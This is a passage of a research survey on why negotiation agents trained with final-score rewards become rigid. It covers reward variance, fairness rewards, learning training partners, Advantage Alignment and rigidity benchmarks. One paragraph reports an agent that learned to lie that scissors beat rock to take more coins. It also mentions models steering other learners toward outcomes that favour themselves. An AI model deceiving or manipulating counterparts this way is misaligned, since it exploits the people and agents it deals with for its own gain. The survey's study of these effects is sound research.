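H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning Z, H(Z | X) is its variety for a fixed input X, and I(X; Z) is how much the reasoning depends on the input. That dependence can be estimated by checking whether a piece of reasoning is more probable under the problem that produced it than under the others in the batch. When the reasoning has become a template, this check identifies the right problem no more often than guessing would.

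They attribute this to two forces that act on the model during training. The first is the reward, which pushes the model towards better responses to each problem, but only if different attempts at that problem earn different rewards. The second comes from terms that keep the model close to its original behaviour or keep its output varied, and it acts the same way on every problem. When all attempts earn nearly the same reward, only the second force is left, and it gradually reduces the differences between the model's responses to different problems.

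To test this, Wang and colleagues sorted puzzles by how much the rewards varied between attempts and trained a separate model on each quarter. The model trained on the quarter with the most variation solved 21.1 percent of the puzzles, and the one trained on the quarter with the least solved 11.0 percent. The measure of dependence on the input fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

A soft partner may cause this narrowing. Once an agent always demands 8 and its partner always accepts, every attempt earns the same reward. The reward then no longer affects the agent, and the other training terms can erode whatever responsiveness it had. Dropping such scenarios from training would stop the erosion, but it would not teach the agent how to answer a refusal. This is still an inference, because all the *RAGEN-2* experiments used a single agent with no opponent.

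If narrowing is the main cause, rigidity should increase as training goes on, and the spread of rewards within each scenario should shrink first. Exploration bonuses or a better choice of scenarios should also reduce the rigidity, even if the final score remains the only measure of success.

### What the final score does and does not require

None of these mechanisms makes a fixed style the best policy. A policy can use everything said so far in the negotiation, and fixed styles are the policies that ignore most of it, so the best policy overall can never score lower than the best fixed style. The two tie when the agent can learn nothing useful from the partner's behaviour, as when every partner is soft. This is true even when the scoring rule is static, as in the example with bluffers, where the best second offer still depends on what the partner has just said.

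A stubborn agent could score higher than a flexible one if partners remember earlier negotiations, because partners who know that it never gives way may concede sooner. An agent can't build that reputation when it trains against a frozen partner that starts every dialogue afresh. If an agent trained that way is rigid where a flexible one would score higher, the cause must be the partner, the exploration or noise in the credit assignment.

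Turn-level rewards are best suited to fixing noisy credit. A reward that reflects what each turn contributed would have penalized the ignored question in the three-turn example immediately, rather than after averaging over hundreds of dialogues. Such a reward is hard to find. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes methods in which a language model grades turns that are hard to check, such as planning and communication. If the grades are wrong, the agent learns the grader's mistakes. Also, only some kinds of turn-level reward are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

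Turn-level rewards are less certain to help with loss of variety. They can distinguish between dialogues that end with the same score, which restores a signal for the agent to learn from. But they can also make the agent lose variety faster if one stock phrase reliably earns the reward. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues found templates in tasks with graded rewards as well as in those with all-or-nothing rewards, and argue that step-by-step rewards do not prevent the problem when good and bad reasoning earn about the same reward.

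Turn-level rewards help least when the partner tolerates everything. If the designer derives them from the outcome, they will reinforce repeating the same demand, because that worked. The designer could instead write a rule that rewards the agent for conceding after a firm refusal. This might help with a partner that sometimes refuses, although the designer would then be supplying the strategy. The agent would never earn this reward with a partner that never refuses.

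## Is the reward to blame, or the training partner?

To separate the two causes, researchers have to vary the reward and the partner independently and test the combinations. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) changed the reward and changed the partner, but never both at once. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), Chawla, Wu and colleagues trained an agent on each combination of two rewards and three partners in the books-and-balls game, then had people bargain with all six agents.

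Like Lewis and colleagues, they suspected the training partner. Most of the human dialogues from 2017 end in a deal, so a model that imitates them tends to agree whatever the terms. In one example, the only hat is worth 7 points to the imitation model and the two books are worth nothing. The agent asks for the hat and all the balls, and the model answers "deal", which leaves it with only the books.

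### Two rewards and three partners

The selfish reward was the agent's own points, as in 2017. For the fair reward, Chawla and colleagues borrowed a formula that Fehr and Schmidt proposed in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). These two economists wanted to explain why people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when they bargain one to one. Their formula is

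U = x − a · max(0, y − x) − b · max(0, x − y)

Here x is the agent's points and y is the partner's. The agent loses a for every point by which it trails its partner and b for every point by which it leads. Setting both to 0 gives the selfish reward. Chawla and colleagues set both to 0.75 for the fair reward, so the agent loses three-quarters of any gap in either direction. Applied to the deals from the three-books example, the two rewards are:

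| Agent's points | Partner's points | Selfish reward | Fair reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 0 (no deal) | 0 (no deal) | 0 | 0 |

An agent with the fair reward earns more by giving up a ball to move from 10–6 to 8–8, even if its partner would have accepted 10–6. The formula also changes when the agent should walk away. A deal worth 3 to the agent and 8 to its partner has a fair reward of −0.75, which is worse than no deal. The agent should therefore refuse any deal that gives it less than three-sevenths of its partner's points. Both rewards are still static final-score rewards.

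Chawla and colleagues first trained a selfish agent and a fair agent against the frozen imitation model. The selfish one uses the 2017 method, so they treat it as the standard agent. They then froze these two agents and trained two more against each, one selfish and one fair. Each agent had nearly 16,000 practice dialogues. Any dialogue that reached 20 utterances ended with zero points for both sides. A stubborn agent could therefore fail in training even though no partner had learned to walk out, because a partner only had to keep refusing until the dialogue reached the limit.

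Between 90 and 103 people then bargained with each agent, one conversation per person. They could leave after the first turn and lost little by doing so. Each person received about $2 and entered a lottery for $10 prizes, with odds that depended partly on their performance.

| Reward | Training partner | Walk-aways | Agent's points | Person's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model (standard agent) | 19.8% | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 |
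| Selfish | Fair agent | 24.4% | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 |
| Selfish | Standard agent | 9.7% | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.2% | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.0% | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 |
| Fair | Standard agent | 5.2% | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 |

Replacing the imitation model with a selfish partner while keeping the selfish reward halved the walk-aways, from 19.8 to 9.7 percent. Replacing the selfish reward with the fair one while keeping the imitation model cut them to 5.2 percent. Either change alone removed much of the stubbornness, and the new reward removed somewhat more. Joint points were slightly higher with the new partner than with the new reward, but the difference was within the margin of error.

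The partner made a significant difference only to the agents with the selfish reward. This makes sense because the fair reward gives an agent a reason to concede even to a partner who would accept anything, while the selfish reward gives it a reason only if holding out might fail. The fraction of the stubbornness that comes from the reward therefore depends on the partner. Fehr and Schmidt similarly found that, among people, the economic environment determines whether fair or selfish types dominate.

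The six agents' own points did not differ significantly. Selfish agents earned more from the deals they closed, 6.8 points against 6.3 for fair agents, but lost the advantage through failed talks. The choice of agent mattered more to the people on the other side, who earned about 1.5 points more from the selfish agent trained with the selfish partner than from the standard agent.

These percentages come from only 19 walk-aways in 96 conversations for the standard agent and 10 in 103 for the agent trained against it. Chawla and colleagues also tested only one agent for each combination, so a quirk of a single training run could explain some of the difference. In nearly 30 percent of conversations, the two sides recorded different deals, usually by mistake, and the researchers worked out the actual agreement by hand.

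### More responsive, or just softer?

An agent with fewer walk-aways may have learned to respond to its partner, or it may just ask everyone for less. Chawla and colleagues did not measure how much offers depended on the other side's behaviour, but they had every pair of agents play 388 games, and the scores give some indication.

Two copies of the standard agent earned about 1 point each when they played each other. Comparing their averages with and without failed talks implies that they agreed in only about one game in six. Against the fair agent trained with the imitation model, the standard agent earned 8.7 points. The selfish agent trained against the standard agent earned 5.7 points against it, far more than the roughly 1 point the standard agent earned against its own copy, but only 6.9 against the fair agent. The selfish agent's average stayed between 5.5 and 6.9 across all six opponents.

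An agent that adapted well would have taken nearly 9 points from the soft opponent and settled for 5 or 6 with the tough one. The agent's more even scores suggest that training with the selfish partner taught it to moderate its demands more than to respond to its opponent. A fixed schedule of concessions that finishes before the twentieth utterance could have earned similar scores.

One of its conversations with a person suggests the same thing. The agent values four hats at 2 points each and two balls at 1 each. It turns down an offer of all four hats, and the person then adds a ball. The agent replies that it can't do that and needs the hats and at least one ball, apparently without noticing that the person has just offered this. The person agrees again, and the agent gets an excellent deal, scoring 9 to the person's 7.

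The published deadlock between two standard agents isn't simply a case of rigidity either, because their demands change. One agent values the two hats most and the other the two balls, so each would get 6 points if they took their favourites. But they never find this obvious trade, and argue until the turn limit over a book worth 2 points to each.

The experiment has other limits. It used the small recurrent networks of 2017, and conversations with people averaged only four to nine utterances, which gives an agent little time to work out what sort of partner it has. Chawla and colleagues tried to train an agent against a variety of partners, hoping it would learn when to press and when to give way, but training became unstable. They also did not test a turn-level reward, so while their results show that the final score does not always produce a stubborn agent, they don't show whether a turn-level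 reward would have done better.

### A partner that keeps learning

Large language models make it easier to train both sides, as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) did in *IB-RL*. (Senhao Wang, the lead author, is not the Wang of *RAGEN*.) They write the loss an agent suffers when it moves from a fixed training partner to new ones as

training score − score with new partners = Cov(R, 1 − w)

R is the score of a practice dialogue. The weight w compares how likely the new partners would be to say the partner's lines in that dialogue with how likely the training partner was to say them. The loss is positive when the agent's highest-scoring dialogues contain replies that the new partners would rarely give, such as "deal" in answer to a terrible offer. The formula is an identity, so it describes the problem but doesn't predict its size.

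Their remedy, Isolated Bilateral Reinforcement Learning, trains two separate models on the same dialogues. Each model has its own reward and learns only from its own words. The method compares each model's rewards only with that model's rewards in parallel attempts at the same scenario. In 30 percent of training rounds, one model faces an older version of its partner. The researchers also update the two models at different rates so that neither has to adapt to too many sudden changes in the other.

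In the books-and-balls game, the reward was the agent's own points, with zero for no deal and a penalty for invalid moves. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal for agents based on the same nine-billion-parameter model. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are large language models from China. Cells with two numbers give one for each of the two models that trained together.

| Training partner | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
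|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Qwen-3.5-9B | 89.7 | 79.4 | 59.6 | 56.3 |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 46.2 |
| A model that also learns | 97.4 | 94.8 and 92.9 | 98.4 and 92.7 | 71.9 and 70.6 |

The agent trained with the small frozen model lost much of its advantage with other partners, but the one trained with DeepSeek did not. It reached agreement slightly more often with GLM-5.2, which it had not encountered in training, than with DeepSeek. It failed only against a copy of itself, much as Chawla and colleagues' standard agent did. Training with a frozen partner can therefore prepare an agent adequately for some unfamiliar partners, but not for one as demanding as itself.

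The two models that trained together closed more deals with both outside partners than the agent trained with DeepSeek did. In their deals with GLM-5.2, they won 59 and 67 percent of the available points, compared with 59 percent for the DeepSeek-trained agent, so they did not reach more agreements by giving more away. They agreed 97 percent of the time with each other but about 71 percent of the time with their own copies, so they did pick up some habits that suited only each other.

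Wang and colleagues measured agreement, points and joint value, but not whether the agents' offers responded to the partner's behaviour. No people bargained with the agents. The results are good evidence that training with a partner that also learns produces an agent that can reach deals with more kinds of opponent, but the agent could be using one well-chosen style with all of them.

### The reward still matters when the partner learns

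Wang and colleagues' other task was a sales call, in which the agent tried to persuade a car buyer to accept further contact on WeChat. A language model judged the calls, and the sales reward combined the outcome with a smaller turn-level score. With separate rewards for the two sides, the agent persuaded 89.6 percent of simulated customers in at least one of three calls. When both sides received the same reward, the figure fell to 38 percent, because the two models had developed conventions that raised their shared score but did not work on anyone else.

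Liao and colleagues also tested different rewards with a partner that was learning too. Each player received its own points plus λ times the other's, with λ set to 0, 1 or −1. The model trained on the sum of both players' points (λ = 1) reached a deal with people in 64 percent of games, compared with 76.5 percent for the model trained on its own points alone (λ = 0), even though both players had the same reward when λ was 1. Its dialogues were also much longer, and people sometimes didn't finish reading the long messages.

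With λ at −1, a player's reward is its lead over the other player. An even split then earns as much as no deal, and any deal that earns one player a positive reward earns the other a negative one. In early tests, even the best models trained with this reward routinely failed to reach agreement with people. Training with a partner that also learns cannot teach an agent to compromise if the reward gives it no reason to.

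### When variety helps

Another option, which needs less compute, is to keep the partners frozen but use several of them. Wang and colleagues tried this in the sales task, using one of three large language models to play each customer. The resulting agent succeeded with 64.2 percent of test customers, while agents trained against a single frozen model succeeded with 78.8 and 84.6 percent. The researchers suspect that what the agent learned from two of the models interfered with what it had learned from the third.

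This result seems to contradict the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Weis and colleagues, in which varied partners taught agents to adapt. But those agents had 100 rounds to identify an opponent, and the opponents followed sharply different rules. Three language models playing car buyers may behave too similarly, or differ too late in a call, for an agent to learn to adapt to each one. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a paper on cooperation with unfamiliar partners, warns that an agent trained against a population tends to learn one compromise strategy instead of adjusting to each partner. Such a strategy is also rigid, although it might score well on average.

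Training partners also need to differ in the ways that will matter after training. One small seller model in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, for instance, gained mainly with a buyer from the same model family as its training partners. The number of rivals matters too. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulates a freight market in which carriers compete for customers. When customers became scarce, the share of successful matches fell from 62 to 16 percent for an agent trained only in isolated negotiations. Another agent, trained among rivals, stayed above 91 percent but often earned less than its competitors. The paper traces these low earnings to a mismatch between the agent's inputs in training and in use, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training partners themselves.

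### Learning how one's moves affect the other side

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested adaptation more directly. In their main game, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. One player values each coin at 10 and the other at 1, and the roles depend on private rock-paper-scissors hands. The players exchange messages, then each privately claims a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to them, so every round ends in some kind of deal. Both players do best over time by giving all the coins to whoever values them more.

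Every model tested became greedy under ordinary reinforcement learning. The players told each other their hands honestly but still claimed all the coins, earning 27.5 points a round when they could have averaged 50. They received their payoffs after every round, so the greed wasn't caused by a reward that came only at the end.

Rewarding each player with the sum of both scores led copies of the same agent to cooperate almost perfectly, earning 49.9 points each. But against a greedy opponent, these agents earned 17.5 points while the opponent earned 50.6. The new reward had changed the agents from greedy to generous, but they still didn't adapt to their opponent's behavior.

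Piche and colleagues instead kept each player's own payoff and changed how the agent learns from it. Their method, Advantage Alignment, gives the agent's move in round t the credit

Aₜ + β · γ · Bₜ · Σₖ γ^(t − k) · Aₖ

Aₜ is the agent's advantage, meaning how much better than usual the move turned out for it, and Bₜ is the partner's advantage from the same move. The sum covers the agent's advantages in earlier rounds k, with the discount γ making recent rounds count for more. β sets the strength of the added term.

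Suppose β and γ are both 1, and leaving the coins to the partner has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for the partner. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 2, the credit is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, and training makes this generous move more probable. If they add up to −2, the credit is −1 + 3 × (−2) = −7, and training makes the move less probable. The agent therefore learns to be generous to partners who have treated it well.

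This changes more than the partner. The payoffs are the same, but the credit for each move now depends on what happened earlier and on how the move affects the other side, much as it would under a dynamic turn-level reward. When the researchers removed the added term but kept a pool of older versions as partners, the agents became greedy again in every run, so varying the partner in this way was not enough by itself.

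The trained agents did respond to their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with an opponent that always cooperates. Against one that always defects, they lost the first round and then defected. In the coin game, they averaged 41.6 points with copies of themselves and limited a greedy opponent to 30.0 while scoring 26.2. In one transcript, the partner takes all the coins, the agent does the same in round 7, and the agent returns to sharing in round 9 after the partner does. This agent is not rigid if the test is whether its offers depend on the partner's behaviour.

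The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight runs in the coin game produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a different language model, Olmo, failed. Adapting is also easier in this game than in most of the negotiations discussed so far, because an agent that suffers in one round can retaliate in the next. Someone selling a used television usually has only one deal to make and must respond to the buyer's behaviour before it closes.

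Opponents can also learn to exploit a frozen agent. Piche and colleagues trained a new agent against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The new agent learned to claim that scissors beat rock so that it could take more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B often went along with this. A new agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate instead. Learning to influence an opponent does not always lead to cooperation, however. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language models steered other learners towards results that favoured the models doing the steering. But Weis and colleagues found that two agents that had each learned to extort an adaptive partner became more cooperative when they trained against each other.

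## How can rigidity be measured, and are untrained models rigid too?

Most of the experiments described so far counted deals and points, but a completely rigid program can do well on both. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on TERMS-Bench, a price-haggling benchmark, and compared them with a program that moves 30 percent of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer, whatever the other side does. This program reached a deal in 99.9 percent of the negotiations where one was possible, as often as the best language model. It also earned twice as much of the available surplus as GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model.

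A rigid agent's results can vary from partner to partner, which makes it look adaptive. A buyer that raises its bid by $10 every round pays little to a seller who accepts in round two and much more to one who holds out until round six, although its bids follow the same schedule both times. To detect rigidity, researchers have to find out what an agent's offers depend on.

### Conceding by the clock or copying the partner

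The distinction is older than language models. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, described tactics that depend on time and others that depend on the partner's behaviour. With a time-dependent tactic, a buyer's offer at time t is

offer(t) = min + α(t) · (max − min)

Here min and max are the ends of the buyer's acceptable price range, and α rises to 1 at the deadline. In one version, α(t) = k + (1 − k) · (t/T)^(1/β), where k sets the opening offer, T is the deadline and β sets the shape of the curve. An agent with β well below 1 hardly changes its offer until time has almost run out (a style called Boulware), while an agent with β well above 1 concedes early (Conceder).

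Behaviour-dependent tactics copy the partner. Suppose a seller drops its price from $60 to $54 and the buyer's last bid was $45. Under absolute tit-for-tat, the buyer matches the $6 and bids $51, give or take a random adjustment that helps to break deadlocks. Under relative tit-for-tat, it copies the proportion and bids 45 × 60/54, or $50. (The agent in *ASTRA* also uses a form of tit-for-tat.)

Faratin and colleagues let an agent mix tactics by weighting them, which makes rigidity a matter of degree. If a time-dependent tactic has a weight of three-quarters and absolute tit-for-tat has one-quarter, each extra dollar the partner concedes moves the agent's next offer by 25 cents.

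A recent study of freight pricing shows how different rigid agents can look. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, simulated a broker haggling with trucking companies, called carriers. The broker starts near its minimum price and moves toward a target over ten rounds, with k set to 0. With a minimum of $1,800 and a target of $2,100, its offers would be:

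| Round | Boulware (β = 0.6) | Linear (β = 1) | Conceder (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,821 | $1,860 | $1,934 |
| 5 | $1,894 | $1,950 | $2,012 |
| 8 | $2,007 | $2,040 | $2,068 |
| 10 | $2,100 | $2,100 | $2,100 |

The Conceder and Boulware brokers are equally rigid, because the formula does not include the carrier's behaviour, which affects only when the broker accepts. A carrier would still probably find the Conceder flexible and the Boulware broker stubborn.

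Nguyen and colleagues ran each strategy through 21,000 negotiations with five types of carrier, changing the target price once during each negotiation to imitate a moving market. They also tested generous tit-for-tat and their own two-index strategy. Generous tit-for-tat copies the carrier's concessions in dollars and sometimes makes one unprompted when the carrier has nearly stopped conceding. The two-index strategy sets β from the gap between the minimum and the target, so it responds to the market but still not to the carrier. Savings are the share of the full price range that the broker kept in the deals it closed.

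| Strategy | Deals | Savings | Deals with "hardliner" carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0% |
| Linear | 68.4% | 0.691 | 0% |
| Conceder | 72.3% | 0.636 | 10.8% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 66.5% | 0.695 | 26.1% |
| Two-index | 65.1% | 0.690 | 4.6% |

The linear schedule and generous tit-for-tat have nearly the same averages, although only tit-for-tat responds to the carrier. Their results differ with hardliners, who barely move and walk away early, but Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to generous tit-for-tat's unprompted concessions rather than its copying. Copying did badly with carriers who open very high, make one large drop and then come down in small steps. Generous tit-for-tat closed 6.5 percent of those deals, compared with 50.8 percent for the Conceder, so an agent can respond to its partner and still bargain poorly.

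Nguyen and colleagues also let a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, choose the prices. It closed about as many deals as the two-index strategy, saved less, and took back an earlier offer 2.64 times per negotiation. Its prompt told it to follow a time-dependent tactic, conceding gradually and then more aggressively as the deadline approached. A model that concedes on schedule under such a prompt may simply be following instructions.

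### The Concession-Rigidity Index

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, proposed a way to put a number on rigidity. They used records of people negotiating the price of a house and had four small OpenAI models play both sides of the same negotiation, 100 times each. The seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. The researchers fitted a curve to each side's offers:

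y(x) = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the round and y is the offer. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, gives an S-shaped curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again. The middle of the curve is at d, and b is half the distance the offers travel. The value of a sets how abruptly the agent concedes, and c sets when. Shah and colleagues multiply a by b, after rescaling both, to get "burstiness", which is high when an agent makes a large concession quickly. Their Concession-Rigidity Index is

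CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| · T)

T is the number of rounds, and 1.32/|a| is the length of the steep part, where the agent concedes at two-thirds of its top speed or more. (The paper's derivation puts the cut-off at half the top speed, but that would make the constant 1.76.)

Here are two invented buyers, with bids in thousands of dollars:

| Buyer | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | a | CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
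| Steady | 225.1 | 226.7 | 228.8 | 231.2 | 233.3 | 234.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Sudden | 225.1 | 225.5 | 227.7 | 232.3 | 234.5 | 234.9 | 1.0 | 0.78 |

Both buyers concede the same amount in total, but at different times. The calculation leaves out the seller's offers, so the index can't show whether either buyer was responding to them. If the seller made a big concession just before round four, the sudden buyer may have been responding to it, while the steady buyer may have been following a fixed schedule.

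The index also fails at the extremes. It is undefined for a buyer that repeats $225,000 forever, because b is zero and every value of a fits equally well. The paper gives the range as 0 to 1, but the index can fall below zero when the pace is very even. With a at 0.1 over six rounds, for example, it is −1.2. An alternative version in the paper's appendix corrects the range but still uses only the agent's own offers. The negotiations also lasted five or six turns on average, which gives very few points for fitting four parameters.

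| Negotiator | Buyer's CRI | Seller's CRI | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.008 | 0.58 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 |

By this index, human buyers were more rigid than any of the models. Shah and colleagues interpret the human figures as strategic patience and still conclude that the models adapt less well than people do. The better evidence for that conclusion comes from another experiment, which gave one or both sides a strong or weak position by changing their alternatives and how urgently they needed a deal.

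GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano settled between $233,800 and $235,000. o4-mini's prices changed, but often in the wrong direction, rising from $226,300 with a strong seller to $235,000 with a weak one. When the researchers removed the description of the house and the prices of similar homes, o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000 every time.

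These models largely ignored their own bargaining power, which is a different failing from ignoring what the partner does. The prompts may partly explain this, because they gave strong and weak buyers the same target price of $225,000. A buyer that stuck to that figure was following its instructions.

### Habits without bargaining training

Neither Shah and colleagues nor the researchers in the next three studies trained any of their models on a bargaining score. The models have had plenty of other training, including training to be helpful in conversation.

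TERMS-Bench gives the clearest picture of the models' bargaining habits because every model faces the same 1,800 scenarios. A program with known rules sets the counterpart's prices, and a language model only puts them into words. The counterpart has a hidden limit, a level of urgency and an attitude. With each counter-offer, it moves a fraction of the way towards its limit, but a smaller fraction if the agent has just made a large concession, so it takes advantage of generosity. The six families of counterpart differ in how strongly they do this and in how much their wording reveals.

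Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95 percent of the feasible deals, but their shares of the surplus ranged from 52 percent for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five styles based on their average offers, how often they were the side that accepted, and what they earned from their deals. For example, some opened high and held firm, while others opened high and then gave way. Behaviour varied much less across the six families than between models, and no model changed style when the counterpart changed. Zhang and colleagues call this a "bargaining fingerprint".

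A stable style suggests rigidity but doesn't prove it. An agent that always plays tit-for-tat has a very stable style, yet it responds to every move. The models did respond to the counterpart's wording. Some counterpart families share the same pricing rules and differ mainly in whether their messages reveal their attitude. All 13 models earned less when the messages revealed it, by 1 to 6 percent of the surplus. Zhang and colleagues explain that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure also made them bargain worse. These models may respond too much to tone and too little to price.

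Agents with similar scores can also bargain in different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with real money at stake. Each player privately valued most colours at between 10 cents and $1 a chip. The researchers then replayed the same games with groups of language models and groups of purpose-built Bayesian programs, which estimate the other players' values from the trades those players accept and refuse.

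In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 percent of the maximum possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62 percent. But people tended to offer about one chip for each chip they wanted, while GPT-4o often offered to give more chips than it would receive, sometimes at a loss to itself. The other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. Since no group mixed people and programs, the experiment doesn't show how much GPT-4o would lose by making such offers to a tougher player.

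The Bayesian programs earned the most, 74 to 80 percent of the maximum across the versions of the game. They asked for more than they gave, and the other players often refused. Each time, the programs ruled out the values that didn't fit the refusal and recalculated their next proposal, so they were tough without being rigid. Qian and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's softness comes partly from training on cooperative conversations, but they did not test this.

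*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) examined what a model does with knowledge about its partner. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the warranty and the delivery date. In some trials, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The table shows each side's average result on a scale from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal deal).

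| Who receives the list | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller received the list, the buyer did better. The seller's loss was small enough to be chance, but the seller clearly didn't benefit from the list, even though the model's written reasoning showed that it understood it. To find out why, Cosentino and colleagues looked at every turn where an agent conceded something it believed the partner wanted, and checked whether the same offer improved the agent's own most important terms. For example, a seller might upgrade the warranty and raise the price in return. On average, the agents gained nothing from these turns or lost a little.

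Requiring both sides to write down what they would give and ask for before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient. When each side knew the other's priorities, the share of talks that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent.

Sellers generally moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted, regardless of which side had the list. The same model played both roles, so this behaviour depends on the role as much as on the model. The final price also followed the first price proposed by either side and had little to do with how much each side cared about price. A fixed schedule of concessions would produce that pattern, but so would repeatedly splitting the difference.

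TERMS-Bench is a partial exception because it shows that at least one model can adjust its bargaining to its counterpart when it has definite information. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits, it closed only 1 percent of the gap between its results and those of a near-optimal program. When they told it the actual traits, it closed the whole gap.

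### Changing only the partner's concessions

Language models have bargaining habits before anyone trains them on a bargaining score. If a trained agent is rigid, its rigidity may come from the original model, so researchers need to test that model too, in the same role and with the same instructions.

The instructions matter because an untrained model's style can change with its surroundings. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models through seven negotiation games, with and without a simulated user whom the agent could consult. With a user present, the agents earned 13.7 percent more on average and generally opened with more extreme offers, though they opened with milder ones in the books-and-balls game. A user who gave only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you" produced no gain. Pan and colleagues kept the games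 and the users' preferences the same, and a test of rigidity could similarly hold these fixed while varying the partner's concessions.

Ordinary transcripts are not enough for such a test. If two agents both concede by the clock, their concessions rise together, and each seems to be rewarding the other. The researcher has to control the partner. One way is to stop a negotiation at a chosen point and continue it many times from there. In half the continuations the partner concedes, and in the other half it repeats its last offer, with the wording otherwise identical because tone alone can affect these models. The agent's response is then

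response = (average next offer after a concession − average next offer after none) / size of the concession

Suppose a buyer has bid $45 and the seller, who is asking $60, either drops to $54 or stays at $60. If the buyer's next bid averages $47 in both cases, its response is 0, the same as a fixed schedule. If the bid averages $50 after the concession and $47 without one, the response is $3/$6, or 0.5. Absolute tit-for-tat would give 1. A buyer that bids $47 when the seller stays at $60 but repeats its $45 bid when the seller concedes is exploiting a soft partner, and its response is about −0.3. Accepting the $54 offer counts as a bid of $54.

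The researcher would have to run the test many times because language models choose their words partly at random. They would also have to run it at different stages and report each scenario separately, since positive and negative responses could cancel out in an average.

If the response fell from 0.5 before final-score training to 0.1 afterwards, the training made the agent more rigid, but if it was 0.1 both times, the agent was already rigid. Comparing agents that differ only in their training reward would show whether the reward was responsible. The TERMS-Bench simulator could measure these responses with only a small change, which is to have the counterpart follow a fixed script of prices. The counterpart currently reacts to the agent's concessions, so two agents that start from the same scenario soon face different offers.

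## What styles do language models learn from final-score rewards?

In 2026, three research teams trained language models to bargain, giving rewards only at the end of each negotiation, and the models developed different styles. Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to haggle hard, while Bergemann and colleagues' models lost much of the toughness they had learned by imitation. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Pedro Tabacof and Sagar Joglekar trained four sellers, and the two largest learned to open with an ambitious package of terms.

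None of the teams trained the same agent on a turn-level reward for comparison, so their results show which styles a final-score reward can produce, but not whether a different reward would have produced better ones.

The teams also measured how their models' behaviour changed between stages of training, which is different from adapting during a negotiation. A model can try several strategies during training and end up using the same one with every partner. Liu and colleagues blur this distinction when they contrast their buyer's changes over training with "learning a static negotiation rule". Varying only the partner's concessions would show whether a model adapts during a negotiation, but no team ran that test.

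### A buyer that learned to open low

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to buy Amazon products from a frozen copy of itself. The buyer's reward was the share of the surplus it saved, with 0 for no deal and −1 for a bid above its budget.

Before training, the buyer model opened with bids close to its budget. Over the first 12 updates it learned to open much lower, and its deals became cheaper. Its opening bids reached their lowest point between updates 12 and 20. The seller kept refusing these bids, so the talks ran longer. Fewer talks ended in a deal than at any other stage, and the reward stopped rising. The buyer then raised its opening bids slightly and began closing more deals. From update 30 to update 60 its opening bids fell again, but it still closed about 90 percent of the deals that were possible.

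The deadlock matters because it penalized the buyer for being stubborn, which rarely happened to the 2017 agents in training. Both training partners were frozen, but the buyer's partner refused bad offers often enough for the buyer to learn to moderate its own.

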